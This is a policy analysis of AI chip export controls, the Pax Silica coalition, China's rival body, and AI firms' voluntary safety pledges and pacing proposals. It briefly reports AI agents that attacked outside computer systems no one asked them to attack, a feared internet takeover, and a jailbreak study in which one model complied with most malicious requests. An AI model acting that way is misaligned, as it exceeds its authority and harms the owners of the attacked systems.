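Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few firms can supply them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Three companies, two of them South Korean, make nearly all the fast memory the chips need.

All of these firms depend on lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon with light. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. *Pax Silica*, an analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, describes these machines as a bottleneck.

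The previous generation of machines uses deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. A factory can get around the chokepoint by using these machines to expose the same layer several times, which prints finer patterns. This is expensive, because each extra exposure adds to the cost and can ruin some chips. If 95% of chips survive each of four exposures, only 81% survive all four. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with an advanced processor that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had apparently made this way.

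The centrifuges Kemp studied stayed the same while other countries caught up. AI chips improve every year or two, so a country that masters one generation is still behind.

### An export-control body that includes Russia

During the Cold War, Western governments had a body that might have managed chip exports, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). It kept lists of goods that its members would not sell to the Soviet bloc, and a member needed the consent of all the others to make an exception. Even so, in the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers.

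The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced COCOM in 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Russia was a founding member, which made sense when the aim was to draw former enemies into export control. But the members agree their lists by consensus, so Russia can block any addition, and the founding document says the arrangement is not directed against any state. The arrangement was therefore of little use for controls aimed at China, a close partner of Russia and not a member. Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, is not a member either.

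Members also gave up COCOM's veto. They report refusals to one another, as the nuclear suppliers do, but a government may approve a sale that another has refused.

| Arrangement | Members | Shared control list | Can one member stop another's sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM, 1949–1994 | 17 by the end | Yes | Yes |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 | 42, including Russia | Yes | No |
| American, Dutch and Japanese chip controls, since 2022–2023 | 3 | No, each has its own | Only the United States, for some goods made with its technology |
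| San Francisco Declaration, 2026 | 10 | No | No |

### The United States acts first

On 7 October 2022 the US Department of Commerce began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips. Its stated concerns were weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. The department could act without a vote in Congress because a 2018 law had given it standing power to control exports. The same law exempts its decisions from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review.

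The rules also apply to some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. This stopped TSMC from making the restricted chips for Chinese customers and gave Washington leverage over allied toolmakers. But American toolmakers were losing orders that Japanese and Dutch competitors could fill, so China could still get the equipment unless Japan and the Netherlands joined the controls.

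The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 23 July. The Netherlands, which had kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, extended its controls to the more advanced deep ultraviolet machines on 1 September. Neither government named China. The Dutch rules came almost eleven months after the American ones, which gave Chinese factories time to stock up.

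The allies at first lost less business than one might expect. China's share of ASML's machine sales by value rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, because Chinese factories were buying everything still permitted. ASML expected the controls to cost it 10% to 15% of its Chinese sales in 2024. Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, also came to make more than 40% of its sales in China. The Netherlands and Japan mainly gave up future business in their most advanced products, and some freedom to set their own trade policy.

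The 2022 limits depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed that connection and legally sold the altered chips to China. The Commerce Department closed this loophole a year later. By then DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had access to the chips it used to train the model that made it famous.

China also retaliated, which outsiders in Nordhaus's model of a climate club never do. Each side now controls exports that the other needs. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their rules, China announced export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In October 2025 it announced much wider controls on rare earths, a group of metals whose processing it dominates, then suspended them for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met.

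American policy has since wavered. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China, and later reversed the decision. That December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the stronger H200 if the government received 25% of the revenue. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from a Berlin think tank, calls this use of export controls "somewhat erratic". The Dutch and Japanese have less reason to turn away Chinese customers at America's request if America lets its own companies sell to those customers in return for a share of the revenue.

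### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure everything AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Accounts of the launch disagree about who signed. The *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) from ITIF, an American technology think tank, lists seven countries: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Elcano analysis adds the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, and the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* counts eleven. ITIF counted 25 by August 2026.

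Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, described it as "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). American officials had described the Proliferation Security Initiative in much the same way, and Pax Silica's commitments are about as light. Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that the European Commission confirmed the founding declaration is not legally binding.

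On 15 November 2026 ten participants went further with the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The State Department's statement, reported in The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026), lists the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The list doesn't include the Netherlands, home of ASML, or Taiwan, home of TSMC, although these are the hardest companies in the supply chain to replace.

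The signatories agreed to identify and protect "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure". Both terms are broad, according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site. Sensitive technologies include software, materials and know-how, as well as the parts and equipment for making them. Critical infrastructure includes ports, power systems and digital platforms. However, the declaration has no common list of controlled technology, and it does not name China or create binding limits on exports to it.

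Five working groups are meant to turn the principles into policy. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists their subjects as innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and the security and resilience of technology. The State Department also announced plans for a $250 million fund and for a system, starting in Panama, that would check AI-related cargo and speed trusted shipments through customs. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the fund Congress had provided or the department had spent. The article also raises the question of how a company could correct an error that made it lose trusted status.

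The working groups could still produce a common list, which would close the kind of gap that Chinese factories used in 2023. But India, Qatar and the Emirates sell none of the most important chipmaking tools, so their signatures matter more for where chips end up than for who can make them.

### European hesitation

The EU had signed the original declaration on 25 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). France had at first opposed joining and called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe". The San Francisco text revived the argument, and according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026), member states complained of vague definitions and feared losing their freedom to regulate.

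Part of the dispute was about vocabulary. The Trump administration calls AI "Super Intelligence", while EU law regulates "artificial intelligence", and the Commission wanted the text to state that the two terms meant the same thing. The final version has a footnote to that effect. On 11 November, member states authorised the Commission to negotiate, but it did not get permission to sign in time for the ceremony four days later.

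American controls had also recently treated Europeans as outsiders. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework that would have limited access to advanced chips for some EU countries but not others. Trump withdrew it before it took effect. Then in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts. A Commission spokesman told Euronews that he would challenge anyone to find a more trusted partner than Europe.

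American officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign the San Francisco Declaration within the week. On 24 November a Chinese state newspaper still reported only ten participants.

### What the controls have achieved

The clearest effect is on the supply of chips. Anthropic's policy essay *2028* (2026) cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that, under tighter controls, the United States would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic has a stake in this conclusion because it competes with Chinese developers and lobbies for the controls, but the essay also quotes executives at Chinese companies who blame the controls for their shortage of chips.

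The gap between the models themselves is much smaller. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that American models led by "at least several months", though it said such estimates are uncertain.

Better methods explain part of the difference. Suppose they cut the computing power needed for a given result to a sixth each year. A developer with one eleventh of the leader's computing power could then match today's best model about 16 months from now, if it learned the new methods as they appeared. Under these assumptions, chip controls can keep an outsider behind the leader indefinitely, but the outsider would reach any particular dangerous capability little more than a year after the leader.

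Anthropic responds in its essay that finding better methods also takes computing power, because researchers have to run experiments. The company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, only partly supported this in December 2026. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that improved methods had dominated recent progress, though computing power remained perhaps the most important resource for research.

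Leakage explains more of the difference. The simplest kind is smuggling. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. The wide range reflects how little anyone knows about the scale of smuggling. Controls on chipmaking machines are much easier to enforce than controls on chips, because a lithography machine fills a room and needs its maker's engineers to keep it running, while a banned chip fits in a suitcase and looks much like a permitted one.

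Chinese companies could also legally rent chips in data centres abroad, because the hardware was never exported to China. The United States closed much of this gap only on 19 November 2026, more than four years after its first controls. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

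It is too early to see the rule's effect, but Chinese developers evidently relied on overseas computing. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that computing altogether. That would be a larger setback than most of the earlier controls seem to have caused.

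No chip rule can stop distillation, in which a developer asks a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer gets some of the benefit of the rival's research without paying for it. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale and says it is one of the main reasons they have kept up. A company can close suspicious accounts, but it can't easily tell a customer who is copying its model from one who just asks a lot of questions.

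Some American companies use models from the Chinese developers that their government is trying to hold back. Chinese firms release many models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. The Republican chairs of two House committees reported in November 2026 that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were among the American firms using such models, which are cheap and easy to adapt. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) says that the chairs want to bar them from federal contract work. Anthropic argues in its essay that businesses still use open Chinese models less than closed American ones, and that China's best developers are starting to keep their strongest models private.

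People also disagree about whether the controls will eventually prove self-defeating. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, cites an Associated Press report that the controls have sped up the growth of China's own chipmakers and weakened Nvidia's position in China. Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on chips years before 2022 and still can't make the best ones in quantity. Both may be right, because Chinese chipmakers can gain customers who would have preferred Nvidia and still make far too few chips to replace it. The evidence so far suggests that the controls have slowed China, although by much less than one would expect from the difference in chip supply.

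### A safety norm or a lead

Export licences depend on where the buyer is based and how powerful the chip is, not on how carefully a developer tests its models. A Chinese laboratory that published every safety test would still need a licence, while xAI can buy as many chips as it can afford, regardless of how Grok has behaved.

A country could follow Pax Silica's stated aims without having any AI safety rules. Helberg, one of the officials behind the initiative, calls it an economic security coalition and says that "our security is inseparable from our technological edge", in the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica*. In June 2026 nearly three dozen countries also signed a separate statement under the initiative that favors pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Helberg said governments should approach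 AI mainly as an opportunity and not through restriction.

Anthropic, whose chief executive Dario Amodei has his own plan for an AI coalition, makes the best case that a lead over rivals improves safety. If a rival is only weeks behind, companies are tempted to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A lead of one or two years would relieve that pressure and, in Anthropic's view, put the United States in a better position to negotiate with China about safety.

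The company also cites Chinese developers' safety record. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Once a model's weights are public, users can also remove its safeguards.

A short lead can be valuable if somebody uses it well. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding software flaws. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a careless developer had released such a model first, attackers would have had the same head start.

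But the controls don't require anyone to use a lead this way. American companies also race one another, so even a two-year advantage over China would leave much of the competitive pressure in place. A Chinese government that is permanently cut off may also see little reason to discuss safety with the countries responsible.

The current controls protect a lead that its holders may or may not use for safety. Governments could instead make access conditional by selling advanced chips only to developers that pass agreed safety tests, in any country, including their own. American policy on synthetic DNA already works roughly this way. Under such a rule, a Chinese company could gain access by passing the tests.

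### China's rival organisation

China's foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by calling AI the common wealth of humanity and objecting to ideological lines and closed, exclusive circles. Science and Technology Daily added that splitting the supply chain would raise costs and deprive other countries' companies of a large market. Importing countries made a similar complaint about exclusion by the nuclear suppliers. China's complaint has some merit, because it has had no say in rules written largely to restrict it, but it is less persuasive because Beijing restricted exports of its own metals in return.

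China has also built its own grouping, the World AI Cooperation Organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries.

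Shortly before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared the proposed organisation with fourteen other AI agreements and bodies. Their paper, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored each one by adding its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. China's proposal scored +2, while the EU's AI Act scored −2. Any state could join the organisation without meeting a test of values, and its main aim was to help poorer countries gain access to AI. The scores compare a founding statement with detailed laws, which tend to sound less generous.

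The researchers also gave the proposal only one point out of five for institutional machinery, because nobody had yet settled its budget or voting rules. A founding agreement is progress, but an organisation that admits every state will struggle to agree on strict limits for AI, and China has not presented it mainly as a safety body. Developing countries may still find it more attractive than Pax Silica, which focuses more on protecting technology than on sharing it.

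Many governments would like to belong to both Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation. According to *Science and Technology Daily*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found that many middle powers are "joining everything". Kazakhstan has signed up to both groups. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. The draft does not mention China, and Brookings notes that its wording could also cover an independent effort by Europe, Japan and South Korea, whose machines and memory the American controls depend on.

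## AI companies' voluntary promises and the attempt to slow down together

The chip controls restrict what Chinese developers can buy but place no limits on the leading American developers. These are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, and most of the limits on them are self-imposed. Like a DNA manufacturer that screens orders, a developer that keeps its promises can lose business to one that makes none.

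Since 2024 governments have persuaded groups of developers to make promises together on three occasions.

| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | EU code of practice, July 2025 | White House Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joined | 16 companies, later 20, including three from China | About 25 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
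| Who stayed outside | DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others | Meta, and xAI for two of the three chapters | Amazon, Microsoft and all developers outside the United States |
| Main promise | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Follow set steps for complying with EU law | Set up four layers of checks |
| Cost of a breach | Bad publicity | Closer scrutiny, and fines if the company also breaks the law | Bad publicity |

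### Seoul: each company writes its own limits

Britain and South Korea announced the first set of promises by AI companies at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Each company agreed to publish a framework describing which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would test for them. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its own threshold.

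The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, credit the regular schedule of summits with turning general discussion into firm commitments. They also think the summits strengthened the safety teams inside AI companies and gave the EU's later code something to build on. But they wrote before the Paris deadline, which several signatories missed. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation group METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, which left eight signatories without one.

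The commitments attracted developers from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, a wider group than joined either later arrangement, because they required little of them. Each company chose its own thresholds and could change them later, and nobody else had a procedure for objecting.

### Refusing the EU code

The voluntary EU code is based on a binding law, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2025 the Act has required anyone who offers a new general-purpose model in the EU to document it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

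The code, published in July 2025, sets out detailed steps for meeting these duties in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing and following it is an accepted way for a company to show that it complies. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

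Both companies are still bound by the law despite refusing. Meta must meet every duty in the Act and persuade the European Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission has warned that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information. It must also consider any commitments a company made under the code when setting a fine. Signing therefore saves a developer some trouble, but a developer with confident lawyers may reasonably prefer to argue that its own methods comply.

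For the first year the Commission could not punish anybody for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €200 billion could be fined €6 billion. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began.

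This is conditional access to the European market, and a developer can avoid it only by giving up European customers. The code's list of holdouts matters much less than the Seoul list did, because the Commission can act against holdouts anyway. It is unclear how much the Commission will use these powers, given its slow pace in the case against X over Grok's images.

### The White House Accord

In the summer of 2026 several American companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

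Under the accord, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
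3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone in the other layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks and other large firms organise their risk controls similarly. The weakness is that the last layer is still inside the company. An auditor who finds a dangerous fault reports it to the board, and the accord sets no penalty if the board ignores the report. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

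Public opinion gives the companies some reason to keep their word. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development (The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026)). But the public can punish only the broken promises it hears about, and the companies control most of the information.

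On 3 December the White House added deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, 93 days after the signing. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work a month before there is a common standard to audit against. This is still much quicker than the eighteen months the nuclear exporters took to agree on guidelines.

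Oddly, neither Amazon nor Microsoft is among the six signatories, although Amazon's Jeff Bezos was at the White House lunch that day. Nvidia did sign, and it has a form of influence that the other five lack, since developers everywhere want its chips. The accord does not use this influence, because it does not make chip sales depend on a buyer's safety controls.

### The binding bill that failed the same day

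While the executives were at the White House, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would have set legally binding rules on many of the same matters. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the bill's terms. A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would have set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have had to write safety plans, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report any safety or security incident within 30 days, or within 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

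Warner asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He said that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with the growing number of differing state laws, and warned against legislating hastily.

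The failed request is little evidence of how many senators supported the bill, because unanimous consent gives each of the hundred senators a veto, as the consensus rule in Geneva does for each delegation. Senators normally use it for uncontroversial business, but it was the only quick route available. Warner expected Congress to be away until after the elections on 3 November and said he would keep pushing the bill, according to Belmore (2026), *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, which draws on a statement by his office and a press appearance.

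Cruz's objection about concentrated power deserves an answer, because a board that can delay a model for 45 days could also favour one company over another. Cruz told the Senate that he was working on a different bill with Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. That same morning, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

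Another Democrat, Brian Schatz, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" (first sales of shares to the public) would voluntarily regulate themselves. Seven weeks later, Anthropic completed the largest IPO on record.

### Anthropic withdraws a promise to stop

Anthropic had once made a stronger promise than any in the accord. In 2023 it published a policy under which it would stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that drops the unconditional promise to pause and separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

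The company's main reason was that pausing alone might make matters worse. It argued in the new policy that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company also said that tests for dangerous capabilities were less conclusive than it had hoped and that governments had been slow to act.

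The first of these reasons fairly describes free riding, but it was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The promise had since become harder to keep, because the company had far more customers to lose and its models were much closer to the thresholds. Other developers have little reason to rely on a promise to stop if it lapses when stopping becomes expensive.

Many people outside the company took this view. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories complained that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according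 to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so some presumably object to the racing and others to the warnings. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

Amodei defends Anthropic's approach as a "race to the top", in which a successful developer shows that careful practices are possible and rivals copy them. For example, when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. This could influence an outsider that no regulator can reach, but the only evidence for this effect is his own account.

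He also concedes that a company at the front speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers this the main objection. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that running both races is not worth it if even the best current practices are inadequate, and notes that a company can set an example from second place.

### Two essays on pacing

By September 2026 Amodei had concluded that better safety work was no longer enough and that the industry had to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which he thought had been driving much faster progress since the summer. The second was an incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared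 that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access like an employee's, to check its training methods as well as its finished models. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

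Anthropic took the first step alone and has since begun working with such evaluators. The other two steps need rivals or governments to take part. The order makes sense, because companies cannot rely on a shared limit unless someone can check that each is observing it. After its first look at Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the increase came from AI itself (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)).

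*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a possible American law. It would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. It would also set a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a significantly better model to help build the next one. The government could block the training or release of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and thinks obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

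He announced several steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for such a law:

- It delayed pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. That is at least six weeks, and Amodei said the delay would be longer if safety work had not progressed enough by then.
- It moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.
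- It paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research.

Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei says it will recover "some (but far from all)" of the delay (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. The company's shares rose 15.9% that day, though other news may have contributed.

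### How much time six weeks buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though it adds that the true figure is probably slightly higher (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The forecasters use a computer model of AI progress in which AI systems increasingly speed up the research that produces their successors. They apply a policy to the model and estimate how long the policy would delay a given milestone. Nobody knows the right values for many of the inputs, so they run the model with a wide range of values and report the median result.

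Two to three days is only about 5% to 7% of six weeks. The estimate is low partly because Anthropic is delaying one training run while the rest of its research continues. If researchers find better methods in December, the new model can use them from the start of training in January. The estimate doesn't quite contradict Amodei, because he was describing the delay to his company's work, while the forecasters were estimating when dangerous capabilities would arrive.

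By the same method, a 14-day wait that continued throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The effect is larger than that of a one-off delay because the wait applies again to each new model, and every postponed improvement holds back the ones that would have built on it. A 60 to 90-day wait would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland calls that estimate generous because it assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's own experiment covers only new frontier models.

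All these figures depend on a model of events that have never happened, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. The ranking of the measures is easier to believe than the specific numbers of days.

Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" for a different reason. He says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay could therefore lose Anthropic much of its lead over its nearest rival while barely changing when dangerous models appear. This tradeoff normally discourages a company from slowing down alone.

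His figures also imply a limit on what a group could achieve. If the leading company is four weeks ahead of the next and stops all work for six weeks, the world's most advanced model arrives at most four weeks later than it would have, because the rival gets there first. If every American developer slowed down together, they would have 6 to 12 months by the same reasoning before Chinese companies caught up. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. An American slowdown would gain a year at most unless chip controls lengthened the lead, which may be why he supports tightening them.

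The AI Futures Project thinks even two years would be far too short. It expects making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence to take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. It therefore recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American developers would resume only if China were determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

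Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, since an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. Much of his disagreement with the forecasters is about how long the safety research will take, and neither side can show that its estimate is right. A coalition of American companies could do most of what is needed if Amodei is right, but little more than prepare for a deal with the most important outsider if the forecasters are.

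### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a proposal on 30 November. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

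Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Testers record the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p*).

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one in six, its perplexity falls to 6. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and has fallen fairly steadily as models have improved, so a limit is easy to state as a number.

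Four days later Kaplan published Anthropic's own results on this measure and offered to work with OpenAI on it, but he had serious objections. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. This can make the model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. That would be a kind of leakage within a single company, from training the limit covers to training it doesn't.

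A limit on the computing power used to train a model has a similar problem. Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Because methods keep improving, a fixed ceiling would allow more dangerous models every year. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the total computing power a company uses for AI research and development. This cap would cover reinforcement learning and the search for better methods, but an inspector would have to distinguish research from serving customers.

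Amodei's thresholds address the danger more directly because they depend on what a model can do, but they also require the most judgment. Lifland expects that arguments over individual decisions will be unavoidable because the science of assessing these risks is still poor. A workable agreement might have to combine thresholds like these with a cruder limit that outsiders can check.

### When rivals may not agree

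Even if the companies settled on a measure, they might break the law by agreeing to follow it. Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement to fix prices or restrict output as illegal without examining its effects. A joint decision to delay better products could look a lot like an agreement to restrict output. Companies that violate the act can face criminal fines, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

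Good intentions are a weak defence for an agreement not to compete. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society, reasoning that Congress had decided in favour of competition and that a private group could not justify restricting it by arguing that competition itself was unsafe.

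European law also protects competition over technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. AI developers who agreed to slow down would be holding back a more dangerous product rather than a cleaner one. Their agreement could qualify for an exemption if they proved that it brought progress and shared the benefits with consumers.

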